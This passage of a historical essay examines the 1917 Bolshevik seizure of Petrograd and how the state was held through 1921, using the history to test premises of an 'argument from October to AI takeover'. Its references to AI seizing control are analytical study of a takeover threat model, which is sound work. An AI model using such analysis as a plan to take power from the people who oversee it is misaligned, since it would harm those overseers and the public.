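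Sukhanov's criticism is still a reason to doubt that superb organisation explains the victory. The insurgents left their headquarters at Smolny exposed for days, let Kerensky drive away, and released Stankevich after a patrol stopped his car, a few hours before he tried to retake the telephone exchange. A competent opponent with a few hundred determined soldiers might have exploited any of these mistakes. Trotsky claimed that the rising would have survived the loss of Smolny. Perhaps it would have, but he was defending his own arrangements, and they were never tested.

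### The storming as a legend

The familiar picture of a great crowd charging across the square to storm the palace under fire owes much to a show staged on the third anniversary, in 1920. The director Nikolai Evreinov put on *The Storming of the Winter Palace* in front of the building itself with about 2,600 people, including 1,750 extras and students, 125 ballet dancers and 100 circus performers. The palace had fewer defenders than that on the real night. Sergei Eisenstein and Grigori Aleksandrov's film *October*, which the Soviet authorities commissioned for the tenth anniversary, brought the scene to a far larger audience.

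Several hundred people forced their way into the Winter Palace at the end, and Trotsky insists that they took it by assault. By then, however, many of the defenders had left, some had let attackers in, and the rest had little will to fight. Most of the casualties had come in the evening, when the two sides exchanged rifle and machine-gun fire across the square.

Official Soviet history also favoured crowds. The palace chapter of *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R* describes a call to arms in the factories and group after group of workers coming forward. The book claims that in the days after the seizure "the entire working-class population" defended the new government with "unprecedented enthusiasm". These scenes are poor evidence of numbers, because the party's own organisers had reported widespread reluctance two weeks earlier and the writers were celebrating the state that published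 them. Trotsky mocked another Soviet historian, Yaroslavsky, for filling the streets with masses of workers on 25 October. He wrote that Yaroslavsky had forgotten to explain why the MRC had summoned them or what they did when they arrived.

### Did a few thousand people take the capital?

The number of people who took Petrograd on the night of 24 to 25 October was probably closer to ten thousand than to three or four thousand. By the time the ministers surrendered it was perhaps 25,000, though many of them had spent the day waiting. Both figures are small next to the garrison of at least 150,000, so the first premise of the argument from October to AI, that few people took an active part, holds up.

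The claim is misleading if it suggests that those few thousand defeated the armed forces in the city. They fought almost none of them, because the regiments had begun obeying the Soviet in the days before and much of the rest wanted to be left alone. Malaparte's picture of a small trained force capturing the capital's technical services fits the events of that night fairly well, but he missed that the sentries at the telegraph office had changed sides before anyone came to capture it.

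## How much of Russia the capture of the capital delivered

On the night of 26 October 1917, with Petrograd in Bolshevik hands, the Congress of Soviets approved a government under Lenin, the Council of People's Commissars. It could now telegraph orders to the provinces in the name of the soviets. Bolsheviks in other towns, many of whom had been waiting for those in Petrograd to act, took their success as a signal to follow. But capturing the city did not give the new government an army willing to fight, officials willing to work or money to pay them, and it spent the winter trying to get all three.

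### Kerensky's counter-attack

After driving out of Petrograd, Kerensky found General Pyotr Krasnov, who had several hundred Cossacks and agreed to march on the city. By the evening of 28 October they had occupied Tsarskoye Selo, about fifteen miles to the south. The next morning officer cadets in Petrograd rose in support. They took the telephone exchange and cut off the Smolny Institute, as the Bolsheviks had cut off the Winter Palace, but this helped them little because they had no friendly regiments to call. The Military Revolutionary Committee's forces retook the exchange the same day and shelled one of the cadets' schools until it surrendered.

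*The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R* describes what happened to the reinforcements Kerensky had requested from several fronts. Three regiments reached the railway junction at Dno, heard what had happened in the capital and sent delegates to tell the MRC they would not fight. The men on two troop trains at Osipovichi elected a committee and voted never to march on Petrograd. Three squadrons of Amur Cossacks reached Krasnov, but they refused even to stand guard and moved into nearby villages. The book's battle scenes are propaganda, but these refusals match the ones Rabinowitch found among the troops Kerensky had summoned a few days earlier.

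On 30 October about 10,000 Red Guards, sailors and soldiers met Krasnov's men on the Pulkovo Heights, just outside the city. The defenders began with two field guns and suffered heavy losses from the Cossack artillery until three more batteries arrived around noon and the Cossacks fell back. Within two days the Cossacks had made terms and Kerensky had fled. Lenin and Trotsky thought the army would have marched on a Bolshevik Petrograd in July, but in October most of the units Kerensky called on refused.

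### The railway union's ultimatum

The railway workers' union was harder to deal with. Its executive committee, known as Vikzhel, refused to take orders from the MRC. According to *Strike of State Employees* (1917), a report in the Socialist Revolutionaries' newspaper *Delo Naroda*, the union considered a strike against the Bolsheviks but decided against it because it would have interrupted the food supply. On 29 October Vikzhel telegraphed the whole country that all rail traffic would stop at midnight unless the fighting in Petrograd and Moscow ended. It also demanded a government of all the socialist parties, from the Bolsheviks to the moderate Popular Socialists.

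The government had to take Vikzhel's threat seriously because soldiers could occupy the stations but not run the trains. However, Vikzhel may not have been able to carry it out. A member of the union's auditing committee noted in his diary that the clerks and senior officials leaned towards the Kadets, while the workshops were almost entirely Bolshevik.

Both sides agreed to talk. Kerensky wanted time, and many leading Bolsheviks still wanted the coalition that Lenin had tried to prevent. By 2 November, with Krasnov beaten and Moscow nearly won, Lenin and his supporters on the Central Committee had decided to break off the talks. Kamenev, Zinoviev and three others resigned from the committee in protest. The rail strike never took place. In December the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, who had more support in the villages than the Bolsheviks, joined the government, but they left it in March.

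### A week of fighting in Moscow

The Bolsheviks had to fight for about a week in Moscow, and hundreds of people died, according to Gateway to Russia's *Under fire*. The exact toll is uncertain. Atabekian noted in the 1917 eyewitness account *The Bloody Week in Moscow* that nobody had yet counted the victims.

The party had won over the Petrograd garrison in advance, but not the Moscow garrison. Moscow still had separate soviets for workers and soldiers, and the Socialist Revolutionaries were strong among the soldiers. The city's Bolshevik leaders had opposed an armed seizure, and they formed their own Military Revolutionary Committee only on 25 October. Colonel Konstantin Ryabtsev, who commanded the Moscow Military District, also had more forces to draw on than Kerensky. According to the official Soviet history, in a chapter on the Marxists Internet Archive, he could rely on at most 20,000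 men, of whom only the cadets and officers were properly trained. The Bolsheviks armed more than 10,000 volunteers, according to Gateway to Russia's *How Bolsheviks bombed the Kremlin*, and some regiments supported them.

Revolutionary soldiers occupied the Kremlin, the fortress at the centre of Moscow, on 26 October without resistance. The next day cadets took the post office, the telegraph and the telephone exchange, and the soldiers in the Kremlin lost touch with their committee. Ryabtsev told their commander that the whole city was under his control. The commander could not check this and surrendered on the morning of the 28th. The cadets then killed somewhere between 50 and 300 soldiers in the Kremlin yard. Survivors described a massacre of disarmed men, while a cadet recalled that soldiers in the barracks had fired first.

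The government's side now held the city's communications and its strongest position, but it still lost. The Bolsheviks and the trade unions called a general strike, a meeting of the garrison's committees offered its units to the MRC, and by that evening the MRC's forces had blockaded the centre from the outlying districts. Ryabtsev received little help from the front. *Frontline Siberian Cossacks in the October Revolutionary Events of 1917 in Moscow* (Grachev, 2026) describes how even the Siberian Cossacks under his command went from fighting to neutrality. A truce that Vikzhel requested on 30 October soon broke down. The Bolsheviks shelled the Kremlin, most heavily on 2 November, and the cadets laid down their arms in return for their freedom.

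Moscow is a good test of Malaparte's theory, because the side that captured the technical services there lost. Capturing Petrograd did not give the Bolsheviks Moscow, the country's second city, but it helped, because Ryabtsev had been hoping for reinforcements and Krasnov's defeat made them less likely.

### The officials' strike and the State Bank

Most of the government's staff refused to work for it. O'Donnell (2017), in *The Bolsheviks Versus the Deep State*, estimates that the state had about 70,000 employees in Petrograd before the war and that the great majority of its offices joined the strike in some way, though nobody counted the strikers. Many took safe keys, account numbers and ciphers home with them. The newspaper *Delo Naroda* reported that officials at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs laughed when Trotsky introduced himself as the new minister, and that they went home when he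 told them to go back to work.

The Bolsheviks typically sent five or six people, with an armed escort, to take over a ministry that employed thousands. In *New Director of the State Bank*, Pestkovskii (1922) remembered that the People's Commissariat of Finance at Smolny was a sofa with a sign over it. The commissar, Vyacheslav Menzhinskii, was lying on the sofa, looking very tired.

Sailors occupied the State Bank on 25 October, but the government got no money out of it for about three weeks. When the government asked for ten million roubles, the manager, Shipov, replied that the bank's rules allowed such a payment only on an order from the treasury. Obolenskii-Osinskii (1918), the Bolshevik whom the government put in charge of the bank, describes what followed in *How We Got Control of the State Bank*.

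Menzhinskii first sent soldiers and sailors to the bank with a band. This alarmed the messengers and guards, who had supported the new government but now feared looting, and the detachment withdrew. In O'Donnell's version, Trotsky brought the band. The government then dismissed Shipov and, on the advice of some senior bank officials, drew up a decree that allowed the payment without a treasury order. When the commissars arrived with it, two of the officials who had recommended the plan refused to carry it out. The next morning all but four or five officials were on strike. The accountants came in but could not run the bank alone, and none of the Bolsheviks knew how it worked.

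Sailors brought in the men who held the keys and seals, and the commissars threatened them with arrest until they handed the keys over. When the commissars emptied the keys on to Lenin's table, he told them he wanted money. Even then Obolenskii-Osinskii was reluctant to take it by force, in case the accountants walked out too. Less than a week after Shipov's dismissal the accountants, grumbling, counted out five million roubles, and two dozen soldiers came in to collect the money. Obolenskii-Osinskii then invited the accountants to elect two cashiers to go to Smolny and see how the government spent it. If he used the new calendar in his article of November 1918, as seems likely, this happened around 17 November 1917 in the old calendar.

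The strike still failed. Some officials went back after a month, although bankers in the old Ministry of Finance held out until mid-March. O'Donnell gives several reasons for the failure. The Cheka, the new political police, arrested strikers. Couriers and caretakers, who had never joined the strike, told the Bolsheviks where their bosses lived. Officials also ran out of other employers as the government nationalised banks and industry. She argues that the strike helped the Bolsheviks in the end, because it pushed them to build their own offices instead of depending on the old ones.

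That may be true in the long run. In September, however, Lenin had expected to take over the banks with a single decree, but it took negotiations, threats and armed sailors to get half the sum he wanted.

### The spread to the provinces

Piter's Russian history *Старт страны Советов* (roughly "The Start of the Land of the Soviets") has the most useful count of the provinces. Within ten days of the seizure, soviet power had been declared in Petrograd, Moscow and 22 of the 74 provincial capitals. Most were in central Russia and the Urals, but they also included Minsk, Revel, Rostov-on-Don and Tashkent. By the end of the year another 25 had followed, bringing the total to nearly two-thirds. Tambov, Petrozavodsk, Arkhangelsk and Vologda were still outside the government's control, as were most of Ukraine, Central Asia and Siberia. The government took control of Tambov on 31 January 1918, with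 the help of Red Guards from Moscow, and of Arkhangelsk on 17 February.

The Bolsheviks took power most easily in industrial towns and where the local garrison supported them. In some provinces a factory town came under Bolshevik control before the provincial capital did, as Yekaterinburg did in Perm province and Bryansk in Oryol province. There was fighting in Smolensk, Voronezh, Saratov, Penza, Kazan, Tashkent and Irkutsk.

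The rising in Kazan succeeded before the one in Petrograd had begun, according to Serge's *Year One of the Russian Revolution*, so it did not depend on the capital's example. One participant said that the garrison of some 40,000 soldiers would not have let the Bolsheviks refuse power.

Elsewhere, the Bolsheviks tended to set up a military revolutionary committee, their opponents set up a committee of their own, and the two negotiated. Sometimes they shared power until the Bolsheviks decided they were strong enough to rule alone. Armed detachments often came from other towns to help. Where the soviet opposed them, the Bolsheviks might call an "enlarged session" that voted as they wished, or disband its executive. City councils usually lasted longest, because they were needed to keep the town's economy running.

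In Minsk, near the Western Front, the Bolsheviks had 184 of 333 seats in the soviet and could have governed alone. They declared on 26 October that the soviet had taken power. The front commander then brought a cavalry division into the city, and even Alexander Myasnikov, one of the local Bolshevik leaders, did not know which regiments would support him. Two days later the Bolsheviks accepted a joint committee of the left-wing parties, which promised not to send troops against Petrograd. The soviet's bulletin printed the decrees of Lenin's government with a note that they were not to be carried out in the area of the Western Front.

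One of the Minsk Bolsheviks told V. Solsky, a Polish socialist who sat in the soviet, that everything depended on whether Lenin won in Petrograd. On 2 November, just after an armoured train with a Bolshevik commander arrived, the Bolsheviks left the joint committee and took power, and the committee gave up without a fight. A Bolshevik memoirist credited the train, but Solsky noted that it had only one or two guns and a few machine-guns. He thought the signal had come from Petrograd, where Lenin was breaking off the coalition talks. The two explanations could both be true, and in either case a very small force was enough.

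Cases like Minsk are the best evidence that capturing the capital gave the Bolsheviks much of the country. But the imminent Constituent Assembly elections could also explain the calm. Few people wanted to risk their lives over what they took to be an interim government, and most peasants paid little attention to the changes in the towns and waited for the vote.

Soviet power did not reach Georgia, where the Mensheviks were strong, or the Polish and Lithuanian lands that the German army had occupied since 1915. In Ukraine the Bolsheviks set up a soviet government to rival the Central Rada, the national council in Kiev. The Bolshevik government in Petrograd recognised it in December as Ukraine's only legitimate government, and over the winter it gained several industrial centres in the east and south. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2017), German and Austro-Hungarian troops, acting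 with the Rada, defeated the soviet government after Russia made peace with Germany.

### The decrees on peace and land

The Congress of Soviets passed two decrees on the night of 26 October. The Decree on Peace proposed that all warring countries immediately open talks for a peace without annexations or indemnities. The Decree on Land abolished landowners' property without compensation and put their estates under local land committees and peasants' soviets. Lenin later boasted that his party had copied the land decree word for word from peasant demands published in a Socialist Revolutionary newspaper.

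The Bolsheviks did not need officials to carry out these decrees. Peasants were already seizing land, and the government now said they were entitled to it. Soldiers could expect to go home. Millions of people who were under no commissar's command therefore had a reason not to help anyone who might bring back the old government. The decrees came too late to explain why regiments refused to help Kerensky on the 24th and 25th, but they gave other soldiers a reason to refuse afterwards.

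The decrees increased the government's popularity more than its power. Peasants who took land under the decree owed the state nothing in return. The promise of peace encouraged the army to dissolve, which left the Bolsheviks with very little to bargain with in negotiations with Germany.

### The Constituent Assembly vote

Voting for the Constituent Assembly began on 12 November, a date the Provisional Government had set. According to Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly*, Lenin let the elections go ahead though he was unwilling to give up power. The Socialist Revolutionary N. V. Svyatitsky later published returns for 54 of the 79 constituencies, covering about 36 million votes, and Lenin (1919) analysed them in an article that December.

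In these returns the Socialist Revolutionaries won 16.5 million votes, or 20.9 million including their sister parties among Ukrainians, Muslims and others. The Bolsheviks won 9 million, a quarter of the total. The Kadets won under 1.9 million and the Mensheviks under 700,000. Results varied widely by region.

| Region | Socialist Revolutionaries | Bolsheviks | Kadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central industrial, with Moscow | 38% | 44% | 10% |
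| Western | 43% | 44% | 2% |
| Northern, with Petrograd | 38% | 40% | 13% |
| Volga and Black Earth | 70% | 16% | 4% |
| Eastern provinces and Urals | 43% (62%) | 12% | 5% |
| Siberia | 75% | 10% | 3% |
| Ukraine | 25% (77%) | 10% | 4% |
| Army and navy | 43% | 38% | 1% |

The figures in brackets add related non-Russian parties. The regional totals also do not show the cities separately. The Bolsheviks took 50 per cent of the vote in Moscow itself and 45 per cent in Petrograd, against 8 and 16 per cent for the Socialist Revolutionaries. The army was just as divided. On the Northern and Western fronts, the nearest to the two cities, the Bolsheviks won more than 1.1 million votes to the Socialist Revolutionaries' 420,000, but on the distant Romanian front they won only 167,000 to the Socialist Revolutionaries' 679,000.

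### Lenin's case for the decisive points

Lenin gave three reasons why a party with a quarter of the votes had beaten parties with three-quarters. The Bolsheviks had most of the industrial workers, nearly half the armed forces, and "an overwhelming superiority of forces" at the decisive moment in the places that mattered, which were Petrograd, Moscow and the nearby fronts. He argued that capital cities largely decide a nation's political fate, provided they eventually get enough support from the countryside. A party that holds them can then use the state to win over the majority, above all by giving people what they want.

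This is the most careful argument anyone on the Bolshevik side made for the importance of the seizure, and Lenin based it on an opponent's figures. The army returns support him most. Kerensky needed troops who could reach Petrograd quickly, and those were the soldiers most likely to vote Bolshevik, so a non-Bolshevik majority on the Romanian front was of little use to him.

Lenin claimed that the land decree won the peasants from the Socialist Revolutionaries "literally a few hours" after the seizure, but by his own figures the Socialist Revolutionaries took 70 per cent of the Volga and Black Earth vote more than two weeks later. In the same article he describes a much slower process, in which peasants moved towards the Bolsheviks over land and peace, turned against them over the treaty with Germany and the grain deliveries, and came back after living under the Whites.

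He also pointed out that the Whites later lasted longest in the regions where the Bolsheviks had done worst, the Urals, Siberia and Ukraine. This suggests that public opinion may have mattered, but those regions were also far from Moscow, and Svyatitsky's returns left out the Don, one of the main centres of resistance. It is hard to separate the effects of opinion and distance using the votes.

Lenin conceded that without the support of most of the working population outside the factories, his three advantages would have secured only "a very short-lived and unstable victory", which supports those who stress the civil war.

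### Closing the Assembly

In December 1917 Lenin argued that the Constituent Assembly vote was already out of date, because the parties had submitted their lists of candidates before the October rising and most people had voted before they could understand what the rising meant. He had a point, because the Socialist Revolutionaries had since split, and the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, who now supported the government, had stood on the same lists as their opponents. But this was an argument for new elections, and the Bolsheviks held none.

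The Constituent Assembly met in the Tauride Palace on 5 January 1918. Its majority refused to discuss a declaration recognising soviet power, and the Bolsheviks and Left Socialist Revolutionaries walked out. Before dawn on 6 January the guards told the remaining delegates to go home, and the government dissolved the Assembly that day. In a text on the Marxists Internet Archive (1918), Lenin justified the dissolution by arguing that the Assembly's refusal had cut its ties with the Soviet Republic, and that the two governing parties now had an overwhelming majority in the soviets.

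Soldiers had fired on a march in support of the Assembly, killing some of the marchers, and no regiment took up arms to defend the Assembly. The party that had won the election had most of its voters in villages hundreds of miles away and could not find enough armed men in Petrograd to keep the Assembly's building open. This supports Lenin's argument about decisive points better than anything in his article. But closing the Assembly also meant that people who had tolerated the Bolsheviks as an interim government no longer had anything to wait for.

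### Brest-Litovsk

Germany was a much stronger opponent. The two sides had signed an armistice in December and begun talks at Brest-Litovsk, a town behind the German lines. Trotsky, who led the Soviet delegation, refused the German terms but announced that Russia would stop fighting. On 18 February 1918, by the new calendar, the German army resumed its advance, and the Russian troops fled. The Central Committee accepted harsher terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions, and Soviet delegates signed the treaty on 3 March.

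In the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, Russia gave up Poland, Lithuania and most of its Baltic provinces, recognised an independent Ukraine, agreed to withdraw from Finland and ceded territory in the Caucasus to the Ottoman Empire. The usual estimates put the loss at about 780,000 square kilometres and 56 million people, which was less than 4 per cent of the old empire's land but about a third of its population. The territory had also produced most of the empire's coal. The Bolsheviks had never governed much of it, since the Germans already occupied Poland and Lithuania. The heavier losses for them were Ukraine, where they had gained ground all winter, and Estonia, where they had taken Revel in the first days after the seizure.

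The Left Socialist Revolutionaries left the government in protest. The Bolsheviks moved the capital to Moscow that month because the Germans were now too close to Petrograd. The government survived partly because Germany wanted its troops for the western front more than it wanted to occupy central Russia.

### What the government controlled by spring 1918

By March 1918 soviets in most of the large towns of European Russia and much of Siberia had declared for the new government. Judged by these declarations, the capture of Petrograd had gained the Bolsheviks a great deal of Russia in five months, with one serious battle in Moscow and smaller fights elsewhere.

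Obedience was much patchier. People carried out orders they already agreed with, such as taking the landowners' estates. They were less likely to follow orders that required something of them, as the February panic among the troops showed. A town's soviet could declare its loyalty and keep running its own affairs, and the government had few reliable officials to send there.

The Bolshevik government could barely tax or conscript. It lived largely on money from the State Bank and the printing press, while local soviets demanded payments from the wealthy. The Red Army, founded in January 1918, took only volunteers, and the government did not order conscription until the end of May.

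One claim in the argument from October to AI takeover is that taking the capital put the Bolsheviks in a position to rule Russia. This was true by spring 1918 in that no rival was better placed to rule, but the Bolsheviks could not yet force people in most of the country to hand over grain or serve in the army.

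## What it took to hold the country, 1918 to 1921

By 1920 the Bolshevik government held the country with a conscript army, a grain-collecting service, a political police force and a large bureaucracy. Each grew bigger than the force that had taken Petrograd, and they depended on one another. The army ate the grain, the collectors relied on armed men, and the police dealt with people who resisted.

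### From volunteers to conscripts

The Red Army began as a volunteer force because the old army had dissolved and the government had almost nobody in the villages who could make men serve. Figes (1990), in *The Red Army and Mass Mobilization during the Russian Civil War 1918-1920*, describes local brigades of 25 to 1,200 men, who elected their commanders and often voted on plans of attack by a show of hands. The first commissar for military affairs, Nikolai Podvoisky, expected 300,000 Moscow workers to join in February 1918, but about 20,000 did. By 10 May the army had 306,000 registered volunteers, of whom only 34,000 came from the Red Guards. Most of the volunteers were former soldiers, and many left once they had a gun and a uniform.

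In May and June 1918 the volunteers lost to Cossacks and to the Czech Legion, a disciplined corps of Czech and Slovak soldiers who had rebelled while leaving Russia through Siberia. At the end of May the government turned to conscription, starting with young workers in Moscow and Petrograd and men from the districts nearest the fighting. It expected 10,000 to 12,000 workers from Moscow, and about 9,000 reported. In the districts near the front, it expected 275,000 men, but only 40,000 reported in the first two months. Figes thinks the workers came largely because they had neither jobs nor food, since the authorities could not enforce the call-up even in the cities.

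A village could block conscription without fighting. Local military committees had to draw up a register of men, which required up to fifty kinds of information that in most cases only the village commune had. Communes refused to cooperate or never set up a committee. As late as 1919, only 28 per cent of the rural townships in European Russia had one. Some villages called the conflict a war between brothers, declared themselves neutral republics and formed their own brigades to keep both armies out.

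The Red Army began to grow quickly after it recaptured Kazan, on the Volga, in September 1918. In October Lenin called for three million men. The Defence Council concluded in December that the economy could support half that number, but recruitment went ahead. Officials completed the first full register early in 1919 and called up all the men born in a given year, a method peasants knew from the world war and thought fair. An attempt that spring to take ten to twenty men from each township brought in 13,633 recruits out of an expected 118,000. The party was also taking control of the township soviets, which now had to help with recruiting. More than 80 per cent of the men who joined in 1919 were peasants.

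### Paper strength and fighting strength

The Red Army had 800,000 men at the start of 1919 and three million a year later. It passed five million in the last months of 1920, the figure historians usually quote, but the number who fought was far smaller.

| Date | Men on the army's books | Active fighters | Men on the books per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1919 | 1,800,000 | 383,000 | 4.7 |
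| 1 June 1920 | 4,587,061 | 337,620 | 13.6 |
| 1 August 1920 | 4,876,110 | 494,572 | 9.9 |
| October 1920 | nearly 5,500,000 | 700,000 at most | about 8 |

In October 1920 about 2.25 million men were still in training. Others were sick, in reserve or working in labour armies. Figes estimates that no more than 500,000 of the fighters had proper weapons. The total was also inflated, because units hid their losses to keep drawing rations and deserters who returned to a different unit could be counted twice.

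The economy could not equip so many men. In some units between 60 and 90 per cent of the soldiers had no uniform. In May 1919 the army was firing 70 to 90 million rounds a month, while its main arsenal, at Tula, made 20 million. Trotsky, who ran the army, told a conference in December 1919 that the Whites had not beaten the Red Army but "we may yet be brought down by overcoats or boots". On an average day a tenth or more of a unit might be ill.

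### Three or four million deserters

Between June 1919 and June 1920 the authorities registered 2,638,000 deserters, about equal to the army's growth in the same period. Figes puts the total for the whole war at roughly 3.7 million, plus perhaps another million unregistered.

Only about one in sixteen of these deserters came from a front-line unit. Officials classed nine in ten as "weak-willed", which meant they had been absent for less than a fortnight or had a reasonable excuse. Some had reported late to the recruiting station because the call-up order had not reached their district. Many went home for the harvest, and in the farming provinces around Orel the weekly number of deserters was up to ten times higher in summer than in late autumn. Others left to find food or a warm coat.

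Figes describes a vicious circle. Mass conscription produced more soldiers than the state could feed, clothe and train, so they deserted, and the army called up still more men to replace them. Many of the replacements reached the front with a few days' training or none, and they were the most likely to run away.

In November 1918 Trotsky ordered deserters to be shot on the spot, but there were too many to shoot. The authorities registered about 1.5 million deserters from June to December 1919, and courts sentenced 612 of them to death, or one in 2,500. Most of the rest were sent back to the army. Near the front, commanders also took relatives hostage, fined villages and sometimes burned them. Figes judges that these reprisals usually strengthened the Greens, whom many deserters had joined. An amnesty worked better. In the week of 3 to 9 June 1919, 98,000 men came back on the promise that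 they would not be punished, and more followed when the government extended the amnesty.

The largest return of deserters came that summer, when the White general Anton Denikin was advancing on Moscow. In July and August, 230,000 rejoined in the Orel and Moscow military districts alone. Peasants there had increased their land by about a third since 1917, mostly at the expense of private estates, and expected to lose these gains if the Whites won. Levshin (2011), in *The causes of desertion in the Red Army (1918-1921)*, concludes that the authorities managed only to restrain desertion. The return of 1919 supports this, since the government's hold on its soldiers depended partly on how much they feared the Whites.

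### Former tsarist officers

In the early summer of 1918 the army was short of 55,000 officers. Trotsky filled the gap with former sergeants and corporals and with officers of the tsar's army, whom the Bolsheviks called "military specialists" to avoid the hated word "officer". Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, puts the number of specialists at more than 8,000 within a few weeks and 30,000 by the end of 1918. An unusually large share of them had graduated from the old General Staff academy. The usual Soviet figure for the whole war is about 48,000 specialists.

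Many Bolsheviks objected. A party group known as the Military Opposition preferred a smaller army of workers and looser, partisan methods. Trotsky replied that electing commanders had become pointless and technically harmful. He put one specialist and two political commissars on each of the army's leading bodies. Orders needed a commissar's signature as well as the commander's, as they had in the Petrograd garrison just before the seizure. This rule now let the government use commanders it did not trust.

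Trotsky also threatened the officers' families. On 30 September 1918 he ordered army staffs to supply details of the relatives of officers who went over to the enemy, so that the authorities could arrest those relatives.

These controls did not always work. That summer almost the entire faculty of the General Staff academy changed sides on the Volga. But Figes found reports from August to November 1919 of 60 former tsarist officers deserting to the enemy, compared with 373 other officers. Former tsarist officers therefore deserted to the enemy at a lower rate than other officers if they made up more than about one in seven of all officers. The figures do not show whether the threats caused this. Officers also needed pay and rations, and some may have felt a duty to serve whichever government ruled Russia.

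### Quotas for grain

The Provisional Government had declared grain a state monopoly in 1917, and the Bolsheviks set out to enforce it. A decree of May 1918 required peasants to sell the state, at fixed prices, all the grain they didn't need for food and seed, and allowed the Food Commissariat to use armed force against those who resisted.

Officials had to find surplus grain before they could take it, and *Bread and Authority in Russia, 1914-1921* (Lih, 1990) describes how peasants defeated each attempt. When officials asked each household what it had, only poor peasants who had something to gain told the truth. In Simbirsk, on the Volga, officials then had a sample field threshed in each village and estimated the total from it. The villagers chose a poor field, threshed it badly and shook grain from the sheaves on the way to the barn. As a result, Simbirsk changed on paper from a province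 with a surplus to one with a shortage.

In June 1918 the government had also created Committees of the Poor to help find their richer neighbours' grain. The committees often protected those neighbours instead, because a poor family might need to borrow bread from them in the spring. In one village everyone, including the whole committee, had the surname Galochkin. Other committees kept the grain they found. By the end of the year the government was merging the committees into the local soviets.

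The state then gave up measuring the surplus. Under the *razverstka*, a quota system that covered the whole country from early 1919, officials divided the amount of grain the state wanted among provinces, counties, districts and villages. Each village divided its quota among its households, so officials did not need to know how much grain any one family had. Members of the local soviet had to deliver their own share first, and they could lose their posts or go to prison if the district fell short. P. K. Kaganovich, a food official in Simbirsk, was somewhat surprised to find that villages would meet their quotas to get their soviet's members out of jail.

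Lih points out that tsarist officials had used the same method, making the village collectively responsible and putting pressure on a few exposed leaders. The method also changed the role of the soviets, which in 1917 had answered to the people who elected them. By 1919 a village soviet was the lowest level of the state, and its members answered to the centre for their neighbours' grain.

Armed men enforced the quotas. Svidersky (1920), in *The Food Policy of the Soviet Government*, counted 400 workers' detachments with 13,000 men in the 1918 to 1919 season, and a separate Food Army of about 45,000. The detachments registered harvests, moved grain and made speeches. The Food Army, made up of volunteers and conscripts unfit for the front, took grain by force when peasants refused. Outsiders ran the food boards in the grain-producing provinces, where about 80 per cent of members represented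 the provinces that consumed the grain. One detachment had a single leather jacket, the mark of the new authorities, which its commander lent to each man who addressed a village meeting.

Svidersky, who sat on the board of the Food Commissariat, claimed that the Food Army seldom had to use force, since the presence of its soldiers was usually enough. His post gave him a reason to say so. The claim fits what Kaganovich found about jailing soviets, because in both cases peasants gave up grain under threat. But it omits the risings in at least nine provinces in late 1918, when peasants rebelled against conscription and the taking of their livestock, and the wave of larger revolts that helped to end the quotas in March 1921.

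The system did bring in more grain. By official figures, the state collected about 108 million poods (1.8 million tonnes) in the 1918 to 1919 season and 212 million (3.5 million tonnes) in the next. Part of the increase came from territory the Red Army had recaptured. In 1920 Siberia's quota alone was 110 million poods. Officials had first calculated that figure as the most the region could deliver, then treated it as an order.

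At the official ration of 0.4 kilograms of bread a day, three million soldiers would eat about 440,000 tonnes a year, or only an eighth of the grain collected in 1919 to 1920. Yet almost every division had units that went short of food or other supplies. Figes blames distribution more than production, since the railways lacked fuel and supply officials were corrupt. Hungry units took food from villages and from the Food Commissariat's stores, which made the peasants even less willing to deliver grain.

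### The Cheka and the Red Terror

The Cheka, the political police, had only about 120 staff when it moved to Moscow in March 1918. By 1921 its internal troops alone numbered 200,000, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Cheka*. Most of the growth was therefore in soldiers, who guarded railways and put down uprisings, rather than in detectives or clerks.

The Cheka could arrest, judge and shoot people without a court. On 30 August 1918 an assassin killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka, and the same day somebody shot and wounded Lenin in Moscow. The Petrograd Cheka shot about 500 hostages. On 5 September the government formally proclaimed the Red Terror, under which the Cheka could send "class enemies" to concentration camps and execute anyone with links to White organisations.

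Historians disagree about what caused the terror. *Violence to Velvet* (2017), an article that defends the October Revolution against its reputation for violence, argues that foreign military intervention, not the Bolsheviks, set off the mass terror. It accepts that the terror then grew beyond a response to intervention and became a war on peasant "banditry" in 1920 and 1921. Lih's evidence points to an earlier, domestic cause. Lenin and the food commissar issued an appeal on 6 August, more than three weeks before the attack on him, that demanded "merciless mass terror" against the counter-revolutionary bourgeoisie and declared peasants who held back surplus grain to be enemies of the people. They were responding to risings that they knew their own grain policy had provoked. They also feared the approaching foreign and White armies, but the fight over grain would probably have led to mass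 repression even without an invasion.

Estimates of the number of Cheka executions differ more than tenfold. Martyn Latsis, a senior Cheka official, published a count of 12,733 for 1918 to 1920, which is certainly too low because it relied on incomplete reports from local branches. Most later estimates lie between 50,000 and 200,000, and the British historian George Leggett arrived at 140,000. These estimates are extrapolated from partial records, and they become much larger if they include people whom Cheka troops killed while crushing revolts. Nobody can give a reliable total for the Whites either. They also shot prisoners and suspected Bolsheviks, and their soldiers murdered Jews in pogroms.

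### The new officials

Before the seizure, Lenin thought 240,000 party members would be enough to govern Russia. Pipes counted 576,000 state employees in 1917 and 2.4 million by the middle of 1921, ten times Lenin's figure and about one for every 58 inhabitants. The party had about 730,000 members by then, so most officials did not belong to it.

The state had taken over banks, factories and trade, and each needed managers and clerks. Controls also multiplied. The Food Commissariat could send agents to any local food committee to suspend decisions it disliked, and trade-union inspectors checked the commissariat in turn. Figes writes that thousands of Red officers, mostly workers and Bolsheviks, took posts in provincial government after the war and brought the habits they had learned disciplining peasant recruits.

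### Dividing the force that held by the force that seized

By Trotsky's lower estimate, about 25,000 people took part in the armed operations in Petrograd up to the arrest of the ministers. How many times larger the Red Army was depends heavily on who is counted as part of it.

| Force used to hold | Size | Divided by 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Red Army on paper, spring 1919 | 1,800,000 | 72 |
| Active fighters, spring 1919 | 383,000 | 15 |
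| Red Army on paper, October 1920 | 5,500,000 | 220 |
| Active fighters, October 1920 | 700,000 at most | 28 at most |

The ratio of 220 counts every trainee, invalid and clerk among the forces that held the country, but only the people who went into the streets to seize Petrograd. On paper, the rising also had the city's garrison of at least 150,000, most of which had agreed to obey the Soviet and then stayed in barracks. Dividing 5.5 million by 150,000 gives about 37, fairly close to the ratio of 28 for fighters. On either like-for-like comparison, holding the country took roughly thirty times as many people as seizing the capital.

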